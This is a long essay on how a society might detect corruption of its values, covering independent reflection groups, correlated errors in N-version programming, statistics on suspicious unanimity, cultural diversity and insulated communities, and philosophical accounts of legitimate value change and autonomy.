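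A society that reflected only once could not tell how much its conclusion depended on the path it happened to take. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the commenter who suggested tying limits to the values of 2026 called reflection "underspecified and path-dependent", and expected slight variants of the same process to end in fierce disagreement. Someone who sets out to learn all the relevant facts has to start somewhere, and starting with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy would change how they understood whatever they read next. Even someone with a perfect memory might not give every idea equal consideration.

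### What has to differ between groups

Groups with no contact can still go wrong together, because the same cause can reach each of them separately. For their agreement to count as independent evidence, they should differ in at least five ways:

- *Members.* If the same sort of people volunteer for every group, they will bring the same blind spots.
- *Starting views.* Groups that begin with the same convictions may end in agreement only because nobody questioned them.
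- *Order of learning.* An early book or argument can affect how people judge everything after it, so the groups should not share a syllabus.
- *Advisers.* Groups that consult the same AI model, or the same few experts, may all adopt that adviser's mistakes.
- *Tools.* A shared search engine or translation program could hide the same evidence from everyone.

A thousand reflections simulated by copies of one model are closer to one independent opinion than to a thousand, yet AI makes it tempting to run them in place of a few human ones. Similarly, engineers once seldom wrote several versions of a program because each one cost so much, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions now that language models write them cheaply.

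If groups differ in all five ways at once, their agreement is more impressive but their disagreements are harder to explain. Organisers could make disagreements easier to trace by varying the conditions in combination:

| | AI adviser 1 | AI adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| History first | Group A | Group B |
| Philosophy first | Group C | Group D |

If A and C endorse a conclusion that B and D reject, the choice of adviser probably made the difference. If A and B endorse it and C and D reject it, the order of learning probably did. Four groups deciding by coin toss would split exactly by adviser one time in eight, so organisers would need to see the same pattern on several questions.

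No arrangement makes the groups fully independent, because their members would all be human and come from the same society. If that society's values had shifted before the groups separated, every group would start with the shift, and only an older reference, such as an archive, could reveal it.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a moral conclusion is as likely to be right as wrong. A group that reflects on it will endorse it with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Three independent groups will all endorse a right conclusion with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a wrong one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If all three endorse it, the probability that it is right rises from 0.5 to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or about 0.95.

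Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that something, perhaps an AI adviser they all use, has corrupted every group so that they endorse the conclusion whether or not it is right. All three groups will endorse a right conclusion with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.512 = 0.61, and a wrong one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.22. Their agreement raises the probability that the conclusion is right to only 0.73, about the same as an endorsement from a single group that could not have been corrupted.

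| Number of groups, all endorsing | Probability it is right if groups are independent | Probability it is right with a 20% risk of shared corruption | Probability that shared corruption has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

When groups may share the same corruption, their unanimous agreement becomes weaker evidence that a conclusion is right as the number of groups grows beyond three. Ten sound groups would all endorse a right conclusion only 11 percent of the time, so if ten groups agree, shared corruption is the more likely explanation.

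*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. It used experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time, and assumed they would pick an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. It also assumed that 1 percent of line-ups were so badly run that 90 percent of witnesses chose the suspect regardless of guilt. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent, and that probability began to fall after the third witness. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence of guilt than three.

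Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, voted to convict. Most such cases had 23 judges, who discussed the case with one another, so the calculation fits them only roughly. Such a rule could also lead to tactical voting, since a judge who wanted a conviction could vote to acquit to prevent a unanimous verdict.

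In the example of the ten groups, a single dissenter would be very reassuring. If nine groups endorse the conclusion and one rejects it, the probability that the conclusion is right is over 0.999, because the example assumes that corruption would make all ten endorse it. Real corruption would be less thorough. If each corrupted group endorsed the conclusion with probability 0.95, nine endorsements out of ten would give a probability of 0.81, still more than the 0.63 from ten out of ten.

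Unanimity is less suspicious on easy questions. If sound groups endorsed a right conclusion 99 percent of the time, as they might on whether slavery is wrong, ten endorsements would give a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.59. Reducing the risk of shared corruption helps even more. If that risk were 2 percent instead of 20, three endorsements in the original example would give 0.92 and ten would give 0.86. Organisers would therefore gain more by giving three groups different advisers than by adding seven groups with the same adviser.

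The calculation also assumes that corruption is as likely to favour right conclusions as wrong ones. If four fifths of shared corruptions favoured wrong conclusions, agreement among a very large number of groups would push the probability that their conclusion is right down towards 0.2. Nobody can infer these rates from the verdicts alone, and the 20 percent here is invented.

### Programs that failed together

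Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if different teams make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

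Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they trusted because it had already been through several million tests.

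The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the number expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Many of the shared mistakes came from difficulties in the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not always on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. When asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. Separate groups reflecting on morality might likewise make mistakes on the same hard questions, such as those about the interests of people very unlike themselves.

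Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They said that the programs were too small to allow much diversity, that the testing was inadequate, and that the rules for isolating programmers were undocumented. They also reported that a more rigorous experiment at UCLA had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

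Knight and Leveson answered their critics about five years after first presenting the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. The UCLA team had not published an analysis of whether failures coincided. Some of Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked 3,000 miles apart without knowing one another, and the correlated failures all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA versions were probably less diverse than theirs, because the 64-page specification prescribed which algorithms to use. One of the critics took part in a later NASA project with 20 programs, which reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving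 reliability*).

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, since nobody had shown that stricter methods would make failures independent. But their result came from one small program written by students, and they did not say that separate versions were useless. According to figures in their reply, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million. Separate processes of reflection might likewise be well worth having, yet reduce errors far less than we would predict by assuming independence.

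The experimenters could count shared failures because they had a trusted program to compare with. They acknowledged that all 28 programs might contain the same fault, which their tests could not have revealed, though they thought this very unlikely. Moral reflection has no equivalent of the trusted program or the million test cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for software, experiments cannot establish independence where failures must be extremely rare. Organisers of parallel reflection would have to look for likely common causes of failure and remove them. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers do this too, instead of trusting that separate designs will differ.

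### What divergence shows

If the groups disagree, something other than the merits of the question has affected at least one of them, but it need not be corruption. In the earlier example, three sound groups would all endorse a right conclusion only about half the time. The groups may also have taken different paths to different but acceptable outcomes.

The commenters under Dai's post disagreed about how to interpret such a result. One compared moral reflection to factorising an enormous number. Someone might spend a century on it using the best method they knew and still miss a factor, yet recognise it as correct as soon as they were shown it. They might also be hypnotised into believing a false answer and thank the hypnotist for it. On this view, which suits moral realists, a question has one right answer, so if groups contradict one another, at least one of them is wrong, but their disagreement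 doesn't show which.

Another commenter replied that a number has the same factors whatever method people use, but that on some views moral reflection has no goal beyond its own outcome. A third doubted that people have "true values" covering every situation, since they have to extend their values to unfamiliar circumstances and can legitimately do so in more than one way. For anti-realists of this kind, two groups might disagree without either having made a mistake.

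The first commenter accepted that several outcomes may be legitimate but thought that others were not. A reflection process should probably reject slavery and avoid cults, while the exact degree of libertarianism it favours may not matter. This distinction is sensible, but people would use their present values to draw it, and those who had grown up in a cult might count its doctrines as acceptable variations.

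Realists and anti-realists can also interpret agreement differently. If every group concluded that people should put their own children first, a realist might suspect that evolution had given them all the same bias. An anti-realist who thinks a person's values are whatever they would endorse after reflection could accept that bias as part of what makes those values human. For this anti-realist, agreement would matter mainly as a sign that the outcome did not depend on one arbitrary path of reflection. Joe Carlsmith raised such dependence as a difficulty with idealized selves.

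Some tests can narrow down the cause of a disagreement without first settling what value is. If one group relied on a false historical claim, the others could correct the claim and see whether the group changed its mind. If a group's conclusion seemed to depend on reading one philosopher early, a new group could start from the same views and read that philosopher last. A conclusion that survived many such changes would look less like an accident of how the group reached it, though a very persuasive falsehood might survive them too.

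A society also has to decide what to do while a disagreement remains. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A society could similarly postpone an irreversible step, such as editing every child's genes, when its groups disagreed about it. The disagreement would then affect what the society does, without anyone having to assume that the majority is right. But delaying a reform that would end a serious wrong also does harm, so postponement is not always the safe choice.

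### When to compare results

Groups that compare results too early may not have discovered much, while groups that wait too long may no longer understand one another. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers separate reflection in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* because people who reflect together have a motive to manipulate one another. He suggests that two people might spend a very long time apart before meeting again. But either might have become hostile in the meantime, and the other would find it hard to tell. He suggests that they could share detailed histories of their time apart. Reading these would help each person check the other for bad faith, but would also expose them to whatever had persuaded the other.

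Comparing judgments can remove the disagreements that the comparison is meant to find. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examined this with AI judges assessing 280 candidate answers. The judges were unanimous on 43 percent of the answers at first and on about 94 percent after one round of debate. When judges reconsidered without any information from their peers, unanimity still rose to 84 percent. When the experimenters showed the judges random verdicts, 89.5 percent of their subsequent changes were towards the verdict shown.

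Most of the agreement therefore did not require persuasion. The judges may have corrected careless mistakes when they looked again, or a shared tendency may have led them to the same answers. Either way, anyone who saw only the final verdicts would not have known how much the judges had disagreed at first. Organisers of parallel reflection should record each group's conclusions at fixed dates, including early ones, and seal these records before the groups have any contact with each other.

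Custodians could open all the sealed conclusions at the same time, so that no group could adjust its own after seeing another's. They could then release the arguments in stages and record each group's reaction before showing it the next argument. If one group had found an argument that converted nearly everyone who read it, volunteers from another group could read it first while the rest waited. Praise from converts would be weak evidence for the argument, as with the novel in Carlsmith's example, but those who had waited would still be unconverted and could examine what had happened to the volunteers.

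Once groups have exchanged arguments, their later agreement no longer counts as independent. Organisers could keep some groups in reserve, isolated from the rest, as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures does with some of its mass standards. For example, they could end the isolation of two groups after 10 years and of the others after 50.

### The cost of keeping groups apart

Isolating a group from the others makes it safer from their corruption, but also takes away critics who might have corrected its mistakes. The commenter who described path dependence thought moral progress had come largely from ideas spreading through many people with different blind spots, who could point out one another's errors. Another commenter said that thinking needs feedback from an external critic, and warned people to choose that critic carefully.

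The earlier example can show how much accuracy might be worth giving up for isolation. With a 20 percent risk of shared corruption, three endorsements gave a probability of 0.73 that the conclusion was right. Suppose that isolation removed this risk but made each group less reliable, so that it endorsed right conclusions with probability 0.7 and wrong ones with probability 0.4. Three endorsements would then raise the probability to 0.84. If isolation reduced reliability further, to 0.6 and 0.5, the probability would be only 0.63, and it would be better for the groups to stay in contact.

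Separate groups can keep some of the benefits of discussion if their members argue among themselves. WBGO (2018) reports an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which more than 4,000 people at an event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed half the questions. Averaging the answers that the groups agreed on was more accurate than averaging the answers of the same number of separate individuals. This is evidence for using several small groups rather than many isolated thinkers, at least for questions of fact. The evidence is weaker for moral questions, because their answers can't be checked by measurement.

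Separate groups would also have to repeat one another's research and give up friendships, trade and useful discoveries, and children born into a group would not have chosen the separation. Groups that reflected slowly might lose wealth and power to people who were busy competing. Christiano hopes that trustworthy AI systems could compete on people's behalf and protect their resources while they think. But if every group relied on the same system for protection, that system would be another possible source of shared corruption.

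Protecting groups from competition also has a drawback. Christiano points out that a community with badly dysfunctional ways of reasoning would normally lose out to others with more accurate views, but if its resources were guaranteed, it could keep making the same mistakes indefinitely and then spend a great deal acting on them. On balance, he still favours separating deliberation from competition, perhaps with milder contests, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

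## Preserving cultural diversity on purpose

If one society divided itself into groups to reflect separately, every group would start with that society's existing mistakes. Existing cultures start from much more varied positions. Secular Swedes and strictly Orthodox Haredi Jews have inherited different ideas about family, authority and a good life, and they turn to different people for advice. A change that spreads through one culture may therefore miss another, which could then serve as a point of comparison.

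Comparisons between cultures are hard to interpret, though, because cultures differ in so many ways that nobody can trace a disagreement between two of them to a single cause, and each keeps changing for its own reasons. Cultures also exist for the people who live in them. A Haredi family keeps the Sabbath for religious reasons, not to help its secular neighbours check their values, and a government that forbade the family to change would be treating it as a means of comparison. A government can instead protect the conditions that let cultures differ, for instance by letting communities run their own schools and use their own languages.

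### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that because human understanding is imperfect, people need different "experiments of living" as well as different opinions. They can then learn what a way of life is worth by trying it, as long as they do not injure others. Mill credited much of Europe's progress to the many paths its people had followed, and he feared that they were becoming alike because they read the same things and went to the same places. He warned that if people waited to resist until life was nearly uniform, they would see any departure from it as immoral or even unnatural, and would no longer be able to imagine the alternative.

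Mill was willing to tolerate experiments he thought had failed. He strongly disapproved of polygamy among the Mormons of Utah, but he opposed forcing them to give it up, as long as they left other nations alone and let dissatisfied members leave.

Robert Nozick built a political ideal on that freedom to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubts that any one kind of community would be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities, and no community may impose its vision on the others. People filter the communities by trying many, abandoning the ones they dislike and modifying the rest, so nobody has to know in advance which are good.

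But which communities survive the filter depends on what people want. If everyone came to enjoy cruelty, people would gradually leave the humane communities for the cruel ones. Nozick's framework would keep alternatives available during a partial shift in values, but it has no standard for judging the communities people choose.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the loss of cultural variety has already broken the process that kept cultures workable. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he argues that cultures evolve by natural selection, since people copy behaviour that succeeds and groups with harmful customs tend to shrink or disappear. Individuals and firms can try a new tool or business method by themselves, so useful ones spread quickly even within a single culture. But they cannot easily vary norms that everyone around them enforces, such as those about marriage and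 raising children. Selection can improve those norms only if there are many cultures and some do better than others.

In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson compares such norms to the features all members of a species share, which can improve only as some species outlast others. He says that more of today's life descends from life in fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers, which hold many small species, than from life in large open ones. He then compares the conditions for cultural selection in 1700 with those today.

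| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, increasingly under one elite culture |
| Selection between cultures | War, famine and disease often finished off cultures with harmful customs | Mostly differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have an effect |
| Change in surroundings | The world doubled in size about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
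| Change from within | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements deliberately change norms |

All the conditions for selection have worsened, so Hanson expects shared norms to drift away from whatever keeps a culture going. Some of this drift is random, and some returns people to natural tendencies, such as selfishness, that earlier cultures restrained. He considers falling birth rates the clearest sign. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, innovation to stop, and small religious groups with large families to take over. The Amish, for example, number about 400,000 and have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, there would be about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300.

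By Hanson's standard, a value change is corruption if it makes a culture less able to last and spread. He defends this on practical grounds, because people need distant descendants to achieve anything through them. But a culture that lasts isn't necessarily right, since it may last by conquering its neighbours or keeping its daughters from leaving, and a kind culture may die out. Hanson also distinguishes between what survives and what is best. He calls the Amish and Haredim good people, but says their cultures do not value open intellectual inquiry, which is what he values most in his own. He advises people to choose the few things they most cherish and combine them with customs that will last.

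*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection has worked as it should. Hanson fears losing things such as liberal institutions, but this is a loss only to people who value them. Hanson replied that this loss was indeed his concern, and that he describes cultures from the outside to show people that theirs is in danger. His answer is coherent, but it means his theory can at most predict which values will survive. We would still need another standard to judge whether the decline of religion had made people worse.

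The forecast is also open to doubt. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer calls the expected collapse in innovation the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on growth models by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. The Amish projection also requires the group to stay insular and fertile for three centuries, but many Amish have left for more moderate churches.

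Cultures can also correct their mistakes without dying. Rebellion, argument, law and war ended slavery in most of the world, and the peoples who had practised it survived. Hanson's strongest point is that variety matters, because people who share one set of norms cannot see how a different set would have turned out.

### Whether cultures are converging

When the interviewer asked for an index of cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much each kind of difference should count. He gives little weight to food, clothing and holidays, and a great deal to marriage and how many children people have. He infers a worldwide elite culture largely from how alike the ambitious people he meets from different countries behave.

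Surveys show that countries' values have moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they put every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the averages are spread. The spread grew on 27 of the questions. It rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether obedience is important in children.

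| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called obedience an important quality in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| How justifiable divorce is, from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

On the questions that diverged most, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more tolerant of individual choice, while averages in Africa and Asia stayed about the same. The divergence happened mostly in the earlier surveys and then levelled off. Meanwhile, countries in the same region became more alike, so ten neighbouring countries may provide fewer independent opinions than they once did.

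These results count against the idea that everyone is adopting Western values, but they do not refute Hanson. His account starts in 1700, and national averages from 1981 onwards cannot show how far village cultures had already merged into national ones, or how alike national elites have become. The measure also cannot detect a shared shift, because an equal rise in every country would leave the spread unchanged. For example, birth rates have fallen in both Australia and Pakistan since 1981, even as their views on obedience moved in opposite directions.

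Some cultural differences may have very old causes. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, propose that when people migrated or changed how they lived, their inherited customs no longer suited their circumstances, and each society adapted in its own way. Using folklore, music, images of common concepts, and survey answers about norms, they find support for three predictions. Societies whose ancestors lived in more different environments have more different cultures. Cultures also diverged more when their prehistoric ancestral populations differed more in how diverse they were. Societies with more diverse ancestors remain more diverse today, even though a common environment and common norms have made their members more alike. Differences that have survived so much contact may be fairly robust, but they took thousands of years to form, so people could not quickly replace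 any they lost.

AI could make cultures more alike faster than films and television have. Jackson and Medvedev found no clear evidence in earlier research that people who watch foreign media adopt foreign values, partly because viewers often prefer local programmes. But a chatbot can write in the user's language and give personal advice, and people in many countries use the same few models. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) discusses the risk of *value homogenization*, in which models consistently favour some values and neglect those of communities whose languages are scarce in their training data.

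Most of the direct evidence so far concerns writing. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, cited in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as their favourite food or festival. AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. In an earlier experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, cited in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model tuned on human feedback, but not when they used an untuned one. The similarity may therefore depend on how companies train their models, and they could change that training.

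People can write in the same style and still raise their children very differently. *Deflecting the Value Compass* comes closer to measuring values and reports that interacting with language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. The shift was temporary, but people who consult a model every day might have little time to recover.

People also could not safely let cultures disappear and use a model to infer what their members would have thought. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models' descriptions of 40 countries with World Values Survey results from about 1999 to 2023. The models described differences between countries accurately but were unreliable about how each country had changed.

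### Insulated communities

Small communities that stay open tend to lose their children to the majority. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* therefore doubts that subsidies for unusual communities would do much unless those communities were insular, and expects most voters to refuse to subsidise anything that looks like a cult. Hanson thinks that many small, insular groups with deep differences would restore selection, but that keeping them separate would be hard and would greatly reduce innovation worldwide. *Paradox of diversity* describes how cultural differences give people more ideas to combine but make it harder to communicate and work together. On his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson was still looking in October 2026 for ways to make cultures adapt without fragmentation or mass death.

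AI could make it much easier for communities to insulate themselves from outside influence. In one scenario, Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. AI systems have done roughly what people wanted, power has stayed dispersed, and everyone has enough to live on. But AI has filled the outside world with addictive media and expert manipulation, so parents have good reasons to shut it out. They can have an AI write thousands of gripping novels that fit their faith, teach calculus very well without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message their children receive. Staying apart no longer hurts their children's job prospects, because nobody needs to work. If medicine has also stopped ageing, the elders who made the rules may still be enforcing them.

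Optimists expect such communities to open up, because people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. Others think many people care more about a particular belief than about believing what they would if they were better informed, and would switch to another AI if theirs told them their faith was unfounded. This seems plausible for many committed believers, although a thousand years is a long time for any community to agree on what to filter. Insular churches have often split over smaller questions, and an AI that kept out outside arguments would not necessarily stop members from thinking of their own.

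The homeschoolers would give outsiders an unusually independent reference point. If everyone else came to approve of something terrible, the homeschoolers might still be appalled. But their isolation would also protect their own mistakes, which could be much worse than false beliefs about geology. A community could teach its children that outsiders deserve no sympathy, and nobody inside would hear an objection. If the same AI model wrote all the novels and lessons for many such communities, they would not be independent of one another.

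### The freedom to leave

The burdens of preserving a culture fall mostly on members who would rather live differently. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticised defenders of group rights for treating cultures as if all their members had the same interests. She argued that many cultures exist partly to let men control women, and that this control happens mainly at home, where outsiders seldom look. In the 1980s, France quietly let immigrant men bring several wives into the country. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, the women said that polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in crowded French flats.

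Officials who had asked only the husbands would have misunderstood what the culture's members valued. Okin wanted women to participate fully in any negotiation over group rights, especially young women, since older women often help enforce the rules. She added that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, reformed itself. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin was judging other women's cultures by the standards of the dominant Western one. Relying on those standards would be a serious problem if Western values had become corrupted, but the complaints of the wives in France did not depend on them.

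The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gave a more permissive answer in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), arguing that a community may live by illiberal rules as long as its members are free to leave. Okin later objected that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl whose family takes her out of school early and marries her off young may have no money, no qualifications and nowhere to go, and she may lose everyone she loves if she leaves. Leaving is a real option only for members who have some education, knowledge of other ways of life and help from outside, all of which make a community less insulated.

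The US Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, home after eighth grade because they thought high school would draw the children away from the faith. The court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that there could be "no assumption that today's majority is 'right'" and the Amish wrong. He recalled that isolated religious orders had preserved important values of Western civilisation through the Middle Ages.

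Burger's reasoning resembles the argument for keeping a reference, but Justice William Douglas pointed out that the court had largely overlooked the children. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school. Douglas agreed with the ruling in her case and dissented in the other two, because a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut might lose that chance for good. Nozick's utopia raised the same difficulty. He thought children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives, but admitted that their parents might think it important that they did not.

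A community that educated its children adequately and let them leave would be less isolated but more trustworthy as a reference. If outsiders knew that its adults could have left, they would have more reason to believe that the adults meant what they said. The number who leave is harder to interpret, because young people may be escaping a cruel community, or they may be unable to resist the same entertainments that have corrupted everyone else.

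### Detection or containment

Diversity often makes new problems hard to notice, because cultures disagree all the time. If people in Pakistan object to Australian attitudes to divorce, Australians learn only that the two countries differ. An objection is more informative when it comes from people who used to agree, but someone must have recorded the earlier agreement. The surveys show that Australians and Pakistanis once gave fairly similar answers about obedience and then moved in opposite directions, so people in each country could truthfully say that the other had changed.

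Even a clear warning may have no effect. Herodotus observed almost 2,500 years ago that everyone thinks their own customs are best. Canada offered freedom to enslaved Americans who reached it, but living next to a free country did not persuade slaveholders that slavery was wrong.

Diversity is more reliable at limiting how far corruption spreads. Suppose that, by some agreed standard, any culture has a 20 percent chance of becoming corrupted over the next century, and compare three possible worlds. The first has one culture. The second has ten cultures of equal size that face this risk independently. The third has the same ten, but each culture's 20 percent risk includes a 5 percent chance that something they share, such as an AI adviser, corrupts them all.

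| | Average share of people affected | Chance that at least one culture is corrupted | Chance that every culture is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world culture | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten independent cultures | 20% | 89% | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten cultures with a shared risk | 20% | 83% | 5% |

Having ten cultures instead of one greatly reduces the chance that nobody is left to object to corrupted values. If the cultures share a source of corruption, however, adding more of them hardly helps. Having more cultures also does not reduce the average number of people who live with corrupted values, and it makes it almost certain that some cultures will be corrupted and that people born into them will suffer. The cultures that escape corruption can help the others only if people can still learn from them or move to them, and if no corrupted neighbour conquers them first.

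## Judging a change in values by how it came about

If every culture had changed in the same way, nobody would remain to object, but people could still investigate what had changed them. Courts don't need to know whether a suspect is guilty to reject a confession that police obtained by torture. Likewise, people who cannot trust their opinion of their new values might still discover that those values came from a cult, a drug or a secret campaign of persuasion. They would need evidence about the cause and some way to tell a sound process from an unsound one.

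### Ammann's account of legitimate change

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, calls a change in values *legitimate* if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a properly elected government can be legitimate and still govern badly. She prefers to ask whether a change was legitimate rather than whether it was good, because the change also alters the standard people would use to judge it.

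Ammann's main example compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert with a friend who adores the music, but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually loves jazz as much as his friend. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann expects most people to find something wrong with Elsa's change but not with Daniel's. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it.

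She suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the better they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a *proleptic reason*, a dim sense of something valuable that he could not yet fully appreciate. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited weaknesses in her psychology. Cults can also teach members that they are unfit to make their own decisions, which makes it harder to turn back.

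A third person, Finley, has no particular view of jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing Finley many videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company's recommendations serve its profits and may encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she presents her criterion as a starting point. People would most need the criterion for changes across a whole society, but most of those would probably look more like Finley's than Elsa's, so it would be hard to apply.

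One commenter objected that people absorb the values of every group they join, mostly without choosing to, and that this is usually fine. Another thought that an illegitimate change could still be acceptable. Just as someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if they cannot stop in the middle, a person might approve, both now and after ideal reflection, of a change they could not halt once it began. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that ideal reflection would give each person a single answer, or that anyone could know the answer in advance. She accepted that her caution would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow respected everyone's self-determination.

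### Autonomy and personal history

Philosophers have argued about similar cases as questions of *autonomy*, the capacity to live by motives that are one's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential account considers only how a person's mind is arranged now. On this view, an addict who is glad to crave a drug has made the craving his own, unlike one who wishes he didn't crave it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's claim that if someone wholeheartedly supports a desire that fits the rest of his character, then for his responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way".

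The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the common objection that whatever manipulated a person's desires may also have manipulated their opinion of those desires. Checking that opinion would take a further opinion, which would itself need checking, and so on without end. Elsa's cult, for example, could give her both a love of jazz and a wholehearted wish to keep it.

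John Christman therefore added a condition about the past. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) he grants that no one is self-made, but he still wants to separate values that are a person's own from those that are not. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in plainer words require that:

1. the person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to its development;
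2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection accounts for this lack of resistance;
3. the person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Daniel meets all three conditions, and Elsa fails the second.

Alfred Mele's best-known test case is a pair of psychological twins. Charles Manson, the American cult leader behind several murders in 1969, developed his character over many years. Beth becomes his exact psychological duplicate through covert manipulation. If only the present mind matters, Beth's values are as much her own as Manson's are his. Mele thinks they are less her own. According to *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009), he holds roughly that a value is not authentically someone's own if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacity to control their mental life and left them practically unable to shed it.

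Beth could not discover the tampering by introspection. Weimer points out that a manipulator could make the implanted values so central that the victim judges the rest of her life by them and rarely questions them. She would learn more from an old diary or the manipulators' own files.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that Beth would still deserve blame if she maliciously hurt someone, because blame is a response to ill will towards others, and hers is real wherever it came from. This seems right about her victims' resentment, but Beth could be to blame for acting on her new values and still have excellent grounds for doubting them.

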